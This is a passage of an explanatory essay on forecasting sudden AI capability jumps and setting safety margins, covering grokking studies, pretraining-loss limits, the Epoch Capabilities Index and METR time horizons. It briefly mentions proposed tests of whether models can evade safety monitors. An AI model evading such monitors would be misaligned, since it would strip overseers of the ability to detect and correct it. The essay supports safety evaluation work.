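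This helps someone who wants a safety margin only if they know what to measure. Nanda and colleagues identified the five key frequencies from the trained network, and four other networks that differed only in their random seed used different ones. The frequencies don't have to be known beforehand, because one can calculate the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest, as Nanda and colleagues found. But an analyst would still need to know that the network would add by rotating around a circle. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that even switching from modular addition to modular multiplication requires a different progress measure.

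The danger threshold also has to be converted into the new quantity. A formula did this for the ten-step attack, but no formula gives the excluded loss at which accuracy on unseen sums will pass 50%. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. All five of their networks finished memorizing at around epoch 1,400 but generalized at different times. A later theoretical paper, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), attributes the emergence of the frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies an advantage.

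### Phase transitions in a finite network

Researchers often describe grokking as a *phase transition*, an abrupt change in a system's behaviour as a control quantity passes a critical value, such as water freezing as it cools below 0°C. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, explains that a true discontinuity requires an infinitely large system. The properties of a finite system come from a finite sum of smooth functions, so they must vary smoothly. A bucket of water contains about 10²⁵ molecules, so strictly speaking its properties change continuously as it freezes, but the change is so sharp that its difference from a true discontinuity doesn't matter in practice.

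A network has a finite number of weights, so by the same reasoning its curve is steep but continuous. A safety margin depends on the width of the rise. If the logistic curve described earlier has height H and width w (1/a in the earlier formula), its steepest slope is H/(4w). If the score rises by 100 points and w is 0.05 orders of magnitude of compute, the slope reaches 100/(4 × 0.05) = 500 points per tenfold increase. A developer who somehow knew this constant could increase compute by only about 25% from a score of 1 before testing again. A developer who tested after every fourfold increase could see a score of 0.2% at one test and 99.8% at the next.

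If grokking is a phase transition, the rise should also get steeper as the system grows. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on modular addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They treated the modulus as the size of the system and used 13 primes, ten amounts of training data and 50 seeds for each combination. They measured how strongly the network's internal activity was concentrated in a few directions, rather than its accuracy. This concentration went from low to high when the training set contained around 40% of the sums, and the change was sharper for larger primes. The peak variation between seeds also kept growing with the prime instead of levelling off, which counts against an ordinary gradual change. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the width of the transition as shrinking as a power of the modulus.

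A Lipschitz constant measured on small problems would therefore be too low for large ones. If doubling the modulus halves w, it also doubles the steepest slope, so no single constant covers every size. But Bi and colleagues enlarged only the task, not the network, so their result doesn't show that larger networks learn more abruptly.

In a first-order phase transition, such as water freezing, two distinct states compete. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) argues that grokking is a transition of this kind. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes the theory, memorizing and generalizing are competing solutions, and the network switches when generalizing becomes more stable. Near the switch, one would expect some seeds to produce networks that memorize and others to produce networks that generalize.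 Bi and colleagues looked for two groups among their seeds at the largest primes and found only one, although another of their statistics pointed towards a first-order transition. They leave open whether the transition is first-order.

### Forecasting the jump in a single run

Even a steep rise is less dangerous if developers know when it will come. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when the jump would occur in each training run. A forecasting rule can trigger at most one alarm per run, based on that run's measurements. Howe scored each rule on its lead, the number of steps between the alarm and the jump, and on its false-alarm rate, the share of runs without the ability that triggered an alarm.

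The first half of the study uses 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digit recognition. On the digits, a rule that combined several measurements warned of the jump a median of 10,400 steps ahead, about 60% of the delay before the jump. The rule raised no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure.

This calibration failed when the training method changed. Howe altered the training, for instance by holding the overall size of the weights fixed, which moved the jump by up to a factor of about 100. A rule based on weight size alone then gave a median lead of zero. The combined rule also failed, because the change disrupted the measurements that had kept false alarms down. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning but was prone to false alarms. Adding a condition on weight size, taken from earlier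 theory instead of fitted to the runs, kept the lead at 12,400 steps.

Alarm levels fitted on either arithmetic or digits did not work on the other. In one set of arithmetic runs, no rule could keep false alarms to 5%, because some networks that never generalized showed more signs of progress than others did just before generalizing.

The second half of the study uses 118 small language models trained on artificial languages. It tests for *induction*, the ability to recognize when a sequence from earlier in the text begins again and continue it as before. Interpretability researchers already knew that a simpler component, which looks back at the previous token, forms first. Howe used that component as the alarm. Across 30 models that differed only in their seed, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier. A rule based on training loss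 ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. The models' early, partial success at copying did not help predict when the jump would come.

Howe turned the alarms into 300-step intervals designed to contain the jump 90% of the time, and fixed the rule before testing it on new kinds of runs.

| Runs tested | Jumps inside the predicted interval |
|---|---|
| Same settings, new seeds | 15 of 15 |
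| Wider network, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 |
| New learning rate, with a revised rule | 5 of 5 |

Howe revised the rule because halving the learning rate or the batch size increased the gap between alarm and jump to about 2.3 times its usual length, far outside the original interval. Across 80 runs, the alarm always came at roughly the same fraction of the way to the jump, so the revised rule predicts the jump at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm.

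The lower end of that range works like a safety margin. After the alarm sounds, training can continue for another 11% of the steps taken so far. This margin comes from understanding how the ability forms, which the test scores didn't show. It is still a statistical estimate, and 15 successes in 15 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an interval that misses 18% of the time.

The alarm also depends on what else the model is learning. Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token is useful even without induction, then trained ten models that could not learn induction. The alarm went off for all ten. These false alarms disappeared when Howe also required early success at copying. Howe warns that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. Frontier companies also have only one run of each large model, and no comparison runs with the ability deliberately blocked.

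### When the seed decides the outcome

All 30 of Howe's models learned induction, and the random seed affected only when they did. In other experiments, the seed determines whether a fully trained model has the ability.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes networks trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40 digits. The researchers trained 200 networks at each size that differed only in their random seed. At the smallest size, every network failed the 40-digit sums. Once networks had three layers, a separate group of highly successful ones appeared, and at many sizes the scores formed a low cluster and a high cluster.

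As the networks grew, the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high at one size. Someone who trained a single network at each size would see a jump whenever one run fell in the low cluster and the next in the high one. On a related counting task, performance improved suddenly in one series of runs and almost linearly in another, though both used the same data and settings.

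The clusters persist under continuous metrics, including the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. This loss is Lipschitz continuous if the loss on each token is.

They found the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5. Training it repeatedly from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset its final layers to random values 80 times and continued training each time on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs of the 500-million-parameter version split into two groups. One group scored close to zero because it never learned the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored around that level or above.

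The ordinary training losses of these models had a smooth distribution with a single peak, so a company that tracked only this loss could not have told which of the two kinds of model it had.

### Why ordinary noise models do not cover this

Safe Bayesian optimization allows for noisy measurements but assumes that they scatter around a single underlying value. When scores form two clusters, that value may be one that no model has. Suppose that models without a dangerous ability score 5, models with it score 85, and the danger threshold is 50. If 10% of runs acquire the ability, the average score is 13. No run scores 13, and the average is below the threshold even though 10% of runs exceed it.

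The table extends this example to five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before. The last column gives the chance that a developer who trains one model at each size will first see the ability at the size in that row.

| Model | Share of runs with the ability | Average score | Chance of first seeing it here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6.6 | 2% |
| 2 | 10% | 13 | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 29 | 26% |
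| 4 | 60% | 53 | 37% |
| 5 | 90% | 77 | 22% |

The average never rises by more than 24 points per tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a developer knew this constant and the exact average at the second size. The margin formula would give (50 − 13)/24, or 1.5 orders of magnitude. The third model lies well inside that margin, yet it has a 30% chance of scoring 85. The bound on the average is correct, but the developer will build one particular model, whose score can be far from the average.

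Repeating the test on one finished model doesn't help either. Its scores may agree to within 3 points, but they don't show what another seed would have produced. The rule y + E + L·d ≤ T, which certifies models from a measured score y and an error bound E, remains valid only if E covers the gap between a run and the average. At the second size that gap can be 72 points, so a score of 5 gives a ceiling of 77, which is too high for the rule to certify any model, even another of the same size.

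It is better to bound the share of runs that acquire the ability, because that share can change gradually even when individual results do not. If a developer knew that the share was 10% and could rise by at most 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, a model trained with ten times the compute would have at most a 40% chance of having the ability. That limits the risk, but a 40% chance is not reassuring, and estimating the share takes many training runs.

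If a tenth of runs acquire a dangerous ability, a single test run will look safe nine times out of ten. The developer would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the ability at least once. If n independent runs all lack the ability, the 95% upper bound on the true share of runs that acquire it is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, none with the ability | 95% upper bound on the share that would have it |
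|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Frontier developers are in the first row, since they train one large model at each scale. Without other evidence, one safe result rules out almost no outcomes for a second run with a different seed. This matters a great deal to a developer that treats the result as a point on a curve and extrapolates to the next model, though it may not matter to one that only wants to release the model it has tested.

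The size of the random seed's effect on frontier models is unknown. The split between seeds may be limited to certain tasks, since Bi and colleagues found only one group near their transition. The larger Qwen model also shows that variation between seeds can disappear once a model is well above the size a task requires. That is reassuring for abilities that models already have reliably, but developers looking for new dangerous abilities care about the sizes at which those abilities first appear.

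### From toy networks to language models

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that grokking experiments use much smaller datasets than language models do and repeat the data far more often. No study has yet shown that their numerical results carry over to large-scale pretraining, so the steps and slopes from modular arithmetic can't be used as estimates for a frontier model.

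Grokking depends on these conditions. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the possible sums, the network generalized immediately. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Pretraining usually shows a language model each passage about once, which leaves little opportunity for a long period of memorization.

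Learning can be sudden even with plentiful data. Nanda and colleagues also trained a network on five-digit addition with new sums at every step, so it almost never saw the same sum twice. Its losses on training and unseen sums fell together, so there was no grokking, but they fell in a series of sudden drops as the network learned the digits of the answer at different times. When the researchers limited the training set to 700 sums, grokking returned.

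Public language models show an equally abrupt change. Howe examined five versions of Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies from many points in training. After about 1 billion tokens of text, having already seen a random sequence reduced the models' loss on its repeat by only 0.02 nats. In the next saved copies, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the reduction was 9.7 nats. This measure is continuous, yet it rose to near mastery within about one doubling of the training data. The precursor component was already visible at 1 billion tokens. In another model, OLMo-2, it was also present after 1 billion tokens, when the ability was still absent.

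Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They grouped the training texts by when the model's loss on them levelled off and matched each group with similar test questions. Performance on the questions improved well after the loss on the matching texts had stopped falling, and the delay was longer for harder material. The groups improved at different times, so an average over many groups would look smoother than the results for any one group. Measurements of how the model routes text through its internal components tracked the improvement more closely than the loss did.

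Li and colleagues used ten evenly spaced checkpoints from one training run, which is too few to tell how steep the rises were. They also focused on questions that the model was answering consistently by the end, so every curve they followed had to rise at some point. The delay is more informative than the rise. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) found a similar delay for five kinds of grammatical rule. Models learned to handle phrases they had seen in training before they could apply the same rule to other phrases.

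The steepest learning curves in language models come from reinforcement learning. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs for an unfamiliar puzzle game. Before training, it failed every problem in one family of puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. They first rewarded the model for each test case its programs passed, then switched to rewarding only programs that passed all of them. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. The rate then rose sharply, and the finished model solved the whole family.

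The training method helps explain this shape. The model learns from differences between successful and failed attempts, and each step produces 768 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than one attempt per step succeeds on average, so the model has very little to learn from. At 10%, about 77 succeed, and learning speeds up as the ability grows.

Partial credit was not a useful warning either. When Sun and colleagues trained a model using the share of test cases passed as the reward, that score improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, while fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every case. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit also rose modestly and levelled off, but the model never solved a problem.

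The outcome also depended on which other puzzles the model had practised. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues added a training stage before the target family. Practice on pattern-matching puzzles led to near-complete mastery of the target, while practice on number-comparison puzzles left the model with a low score. The two kinds of puzzle were about equally difficult, so a curve plotted only against difficulty or training steps would not have shown which model was about to improve suddenly.

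## Pretraining loss and broad capability indices as measures of progress

Some of the curves in the earlier cases may be steep only because researchers plotted the wrong quantities. Compute doesn't account for better algorithms, and scores on a test of one skill can stay flat while a model improves at many others. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published data on two possible replacements, pretraining loss for the horizontal axis and an index built from many benchmarks for the vertical axis.

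### A limit measured in loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The model reads a text and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a log-perplexity of −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

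OpenAI measured all its models on the same private sample of its own code. The table's values come from overfeed.news' summary of the post, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle column converts each loss back into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki links to it |
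|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative capabilities, which he expects |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Such a limit marks the edge of a safe set directly on the input axis, whereas the old buffers in effective compute measured a distance from the last test.

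Setting the limit requires knowing which abilities appear at which loss. OpenAI learned that a loss of 0.76 was enough for new mathematics by building a model with that loss. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast and is not tied to any particular skill. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

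*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Losses are hard to compare between companies. A loss doesn't correspond to any test result that a developer could act on. Progress can come from outside pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest loss any model could reach.

The unknown floor on loss affects estimates of how steeply capability rises as loss falls. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a tenth of the loss that training could still remove if the floor is 0.50, but two fifths if it is 0.65. If capability depends on how much of the removable loss is left, equal steps in loss bring larger gains as a model approaches the floor, and a Lipschitz constant L measured at higher losses would be too small near it.

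### Loss against the calendar

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, plots the 13 losses against release dates and fits two connected straight lines, leaving an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Suppose an analyst at the end of 2025 had wanted to know how soon OpenAI could reach a loss of 0.76. The lowest loss so far was GPT-4.5's, at about 0.876. Using the old slope as the bound, the analyst would have estimated that the remaining drop of 0.116 would take more than five years, but OpenAI reported a model at 0.76 in November 2026.

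Standard scaling laws also suggested the wrong direction of change. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so Cotra and colleagues note that one would have expected a slowdown. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of further pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027, in which case the new slope would not be a safe bound either.

Part of the bend may be a measurement artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects one, and that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even when the model is no worse. Correcting for this could make early progress look faster and the acceleration smaller. The blog's author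 doubts that an artifact explains the bend.

The graph also has time on its horizontal axis, and the approximate continuity assumption discussed earlier allows sudden progress over time if inputs also surge. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI moved faster along a smooth curve or the curve became steeper.

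### Equal losses, unequal abilities

A limit on pretraining loss makes sense only if models with similar losses have similar abilities. Du and colleagues found this in their experiments, but they tested base models trained on the same text. Companies then train their models further with reinforcement learning, and Jared Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to Pachocki and published Anthropic's loss curve in return.

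Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the comparison, and a Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), gives each model's values. The last column of this table shows the gain in the index since GPT-4o divided by the fall in loss.

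| Model | Loss | Index score | Slope from GPT-4o, in points per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | – |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | no finite value |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 11,000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 360 |

From GPT-4o to o1, the index rose 15.5 points with no visible change in loss, so no Lipschitz constant L could bound the increase. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less on the index.

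The steep slopes are sensitive to rounding. If each loss is accurate to the nearest thousandth, the true difference between GPT-4o and o3 could be from 0.001 to 0.003, which gives slopes between about 7,300 and 22,000. GPT-4o and o1 could differ by up to 0.001, so the slope between them may be finite, but it would be at least 15,500. Rounding hardly affects the slope to GPT-4.5, which stays between 345 and 370. Even the lowest possible slope to o3 is about twenty times the highest possible slope to GPT-4.5.

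According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page, Anthropic's index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of the public index. The public index shows the same pattern. Epoch AI, the research group that created it, gives the first version of GPT-4o a score of 128.3, o1 142.3, o3 146.8 and GPT-4.5 137.2. With these scores, the slope from GPT-4o to o3 is 9,200. The confidence intervals for o3 (144 to 149) and GPT-4.5 (131 to 139) do not overlap, so measurement error is unlikely to explain why o3 scored higher than GPT-4.5 despite its worse loss.

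Suppose an index score of 145 were the danger threshold. An analyst who compared GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 would have estimated a slope of 360 index points per unit of loss and calculated a safety margin of (145 − 127)/360, or 0.05 units of loss. But o3 passed the threshold after loss fell by only about 0.002. A Lipschitz constant of 11,000 would have been large enough to account for o3, but it leaves a margin of only 0.0016. At the 2026 pace, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models falls by that much in about four days.

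Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but not an upper one. A developer can therefore infer from a low loss that a model is at least fairly capable. But a safety margin requires inferring limited ability from a high loss, and o3 is a counterexample to that inference.

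### The missing input

Capability is therefore not a function of loss alone, and the main missing input is reinforcement learning. One could try to bound capability as a function of two inputs, the loss x and the amount of reinforcement learning r:

|f(x, r) − f(x′, r′)| ≤ L₁·|x − x′| + L₂·|r − r′|.

With this bound, the step from GPT-4o to o1 no longer requires an infinite constant, because the second term accounts for the whole 15.5-point gain. But an analyst has to choose a unit for r. If the unit is the order of magnitude of compute, a model with no reinforcement learning is infinitely far from every model with some, so no finite margin can cover the step between them. If the unit is compute itself, the constant has to be large enough for the rate of gain from the first operations, which are the most productive.

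Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that within a few months companies also increased reinforcement learning, spent more compute on answering each question and released models that write out their reasoning. The effects of these changes are hard to separate. Pretraining loss reflects none of them, and Pachocki's own post states that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

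This also exposes a gap in the old testing intervals. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same effective compute when measured through test-set loss, as Anthropic once proposed. The fourfold rule would not have required a new test as the score rose from 127 to 149, and only the three-month limit would have prompted one.

A different problem with raw compute is that outsiders can overestimate it. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far less than outside estimates had assumed. Kaplan attributes much of the progress to better algorithms. An outsider who overestimates a new model's compute will underestimate how steeply capability rises with compute. If a model gained 20 points with ten times the compute but the outsider thinks it took a hundred times, the estimated slope is 10 points per order of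 magnitude instead of 20, and the calculated margin is twice as long as it should be.

### Whether a loss limit would still help

A limit on perplexity can slow progress without certifying that every model within the limit is safe. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assess such a limit as a way to slow progress. In the simple version they consider, companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They conclude that this would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down.

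They are not much worried about comparing companies, because a third party could build a shared test set. They worry more that companies could game the measure. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and its perplexity would be infinite because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but would find it harder to judge an unusual tokenizer or a training objective other than predicting the next token. According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan similarly objects that a company can shift its loss by how it sets up training and formats the test.

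*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes Kaplan's concern that a limit would also lead companies to try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. Such a system could then probably build smarter successors without crossing the limit.

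Their other main worry is an overhang, a stock of better algorithms that companies have discovered but not yet used. If a limit held for one year while discoveries kept coming at a pace that would lower the loss by 0.156 a year, the next training run after the limit ended could use all of them at once. The loss would then fall in a single step by more than twice the distance from 0.76 to 0.70. The limit would make the curve flat for a year and then much steeper, the worst shape for an analyst who estimates slopes from recent models. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well, but they still favour the proposal as it stands because the delay has value and a first standard could improve over time.

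Kaplan prefers several measurements to a single limit. Faisal lists three, which are a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score could be the Epoch Capabilities Index. External auditors working inside the companies would check the figures.

### How regularly the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen

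Benchmarks wear out. A test that separated the best models in 2023 may be too easy for all of them by 2026. The index gets around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that compares people who sat different exams. In a version that Epoch AI used for a related mathematics index, a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a·(θ − b))),

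where b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, a model one unit higher 73% of the time, and a model two units higher 88% of the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, models need not have taken the same tests, since overlapping results connect them. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two.

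Plotted against calendar time, the best score has followed two fairly straight lines. Epoch AI found that it rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. The best score itself jumps whenever a better model comes out, so only the trend line has a finite slope.

An analyst who had used 8 points a year as an upper bound in April 2024 would soon have been wrong. GPT-4 Turbo was the best model then, with 127.3 points. Under that bound, the best score could have risen by 5.5 points, to about 133, by mid-December, when o1 came out and scored 142.3. Measurement error can't account for the difference, because the score rose 10.3 points even from the top of GPT-4 Turbo's confidence interval to the bottom of o1's. Nobody could have made this calculation at the time, since Epoch AI created the index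 later and estimated these scores retrospectively.

In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a finite date, on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to part of the data and tested it on models from the following months. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fitted any single measure nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate, and a developer would get a different L from each curve.

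The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI points out that the other three measures focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well.

The new line has been regular enough to be useful for forecasting. Epoch AI puts the slope since September 2024 at 14 points a year. A line with that slope, starting from GPT-5's 150 points in August 2025, would reach about 168 in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, five points above the previous record and above the earlier trend for reasoning models. They caution that this is only one data point. The 6-point error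 is small for a fifteen-month forecast, but it is a third of the predicted gain.

A more careful analyst could have used the steepest earlier rise as the bound. From GPT-4 Turbo to o1, the score rose by about 22 points a year, which would have allowed a score of up to 178 by the time of Fable 5.2. That bound held over the fifteen months as a whole. But the only reason to trust it was that the score had never risen faster, and the same was true of 8 points a year in early 2024.

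### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures capability in human working time, a unit that is easier to picture. Human experts attempt more than a hundred software tasks, and the time they take measures each task's difficulty. An AI agent, a model with tools that acts on its own, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate as a function of human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which this curve passes 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the agent may finish them much sooner.

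The horizon grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI found that growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would mean a doubling about every five months. This acceleration came around the time of the first reasoning models, six months after the one in Epoch's own index.

Ajeya Cotra had good reasons to know this trend well but still underestimated the next step. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That is 1.26 doublings in two and a half months, or about six a year, compared with a little less than two a year on the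 earlier trend.

It may also have been almost no progress. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge it. This uncertainty enters the rule y + E + L·d ≤ T as E, the measurement error. With a danger threshold of 40 hours, about one working week, and a bound of 1.9 doublings a year, a horizon of exactly five hours leaves a margin of three doublings, or 19 months. In a January revision of its tests, METR (2026) put the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 at 2.3 times the estimate. Applying that ratio to the five-hour horizon gives an upper end of 11.5 hours, which reduces the margin to 11 months. For Opus 4.6, the upper end is already past 40 hours, so the rule cannot certify even the model that METR tested, whatever the value of L.

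The revision had already narrowed the intervals by adding tasks. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, and it found that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. In May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, a model that stood out for its hacking, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A smooth curve is of little help for frontier models if their capabilities can't be measured reliably.

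### Capability has no natural unit

Both measures look regular partly because of how their designers scaled them. The time horizon follows a straight line only on a logarithmic axis. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure has units of equal size. He compares the Epoch index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, because the spacing comes from the statistical model. Likewise, item response theory treats a rise in your chance of beating someone on a mathematics test from 50% to 73%, and then to 88%, as two one-unit gains, but they are not equal gains in mathematical ability.

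Lewis compares prediction loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence, but not linearly. A fall from 0.91 to 0.90 may therefore mean something different from a fall from 0.71 to 0.70.

Lipschitz bounds have a serious problem because L depends on the scale used to measure capability. If f(x) is the score on one scale and g converts it to another, the slope on the new scale is g′(f(x))·f′(x), so stretching the scale at some scores makes the curve steeper there. For example, if a model has a horizon of five hours that keeps doubling every seven months, and the threshold is 40 hours, three analysts who all use correct slopes from this curve get very different margins.

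| Scale and slope used as the bound | L | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings, constant slope | 1.7 doublings a year | 21 months |
| Hours, slope at the latest model | 5.9 hours a year | 5.9 years |
| Hours, steepest slope before the threshold | 47.5 hours a year | 9 months |

The analyst who measures in doublings estimates the margin correctly. The one who uses the steepest slope in hours underestimates it, which is too cautious but safe, and the one who uses the latest slope in hours overestimates it more than threefold. Only someone who already knew growth was exponential could have picked the right scale. If the horizon had instead grown by a fixed number of hours a year, the latest slope in hours would have been correct.

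An analyst can turn any rising series of past scores into a straight line by stretching the vertical axis in the right places. A straight trend is therefore evidence about the next model only if the scale was fixed before that model's scores arrived, as the Epoch index was when Fable 5.2 came out.

A company can set a danger threshold on any scale that ranks models correctly, even if the scale's units are unequal. For example, if it considers a model dangerous once the model completes a certain attack half the time, that threshold will correspond to a point on the scale. A safety margin is harder to set on such a scale because it depends on how far below the threshold a model is and how fast it is approaching.

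Lewis also doubts that the 2024 bends in the index and the time horizon confirm each other. People design and choose benchmarks with current models' abilities in mind, so a shared measurement flaw could produce the same bend in both.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task horizons derived from the Epoch index with OpenAI's and Google's estimates of how long a task their models can complete in the companies' own research work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that analysts derived from the index were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than real work and that agents do worse on messy ones. A margin based on benchmarks may therefore be too short for dangers that require messy, real-world work. Naam also finds that the gap between the two kinds of measure is growing, so no fixed factor would correct the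 margin.

### One skill inside a smooth average

A bound on an average only weakly bounds each task in it, as the earlier example with 17 benchmarks showed, and this is still true when the index uses item response theory. Suppose an index combines 40 equally weighted benchmarks, each with a = 1. A model scores 50% on 39 of them and 10% on the last, which tests a dangerous skill. Its successor scores the same on the 39 and 90% on the dangerous one. If the difficulties stay fixed, the estimated ability rises by only 0.08 units. That would be one of the smallest gains on record, and it would raise the expected score on an ordinary benchmark from 50% to 52%.

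The item response model behind the index assumes that a single ability explains every score, so a sudden jump on only one benchmark fits it poorly. The assumption works well when skills improve together, so the index forecasts general progress. It fails for a skill that a company has started to train directly, or one that depends on a component the AI model has just acquired.

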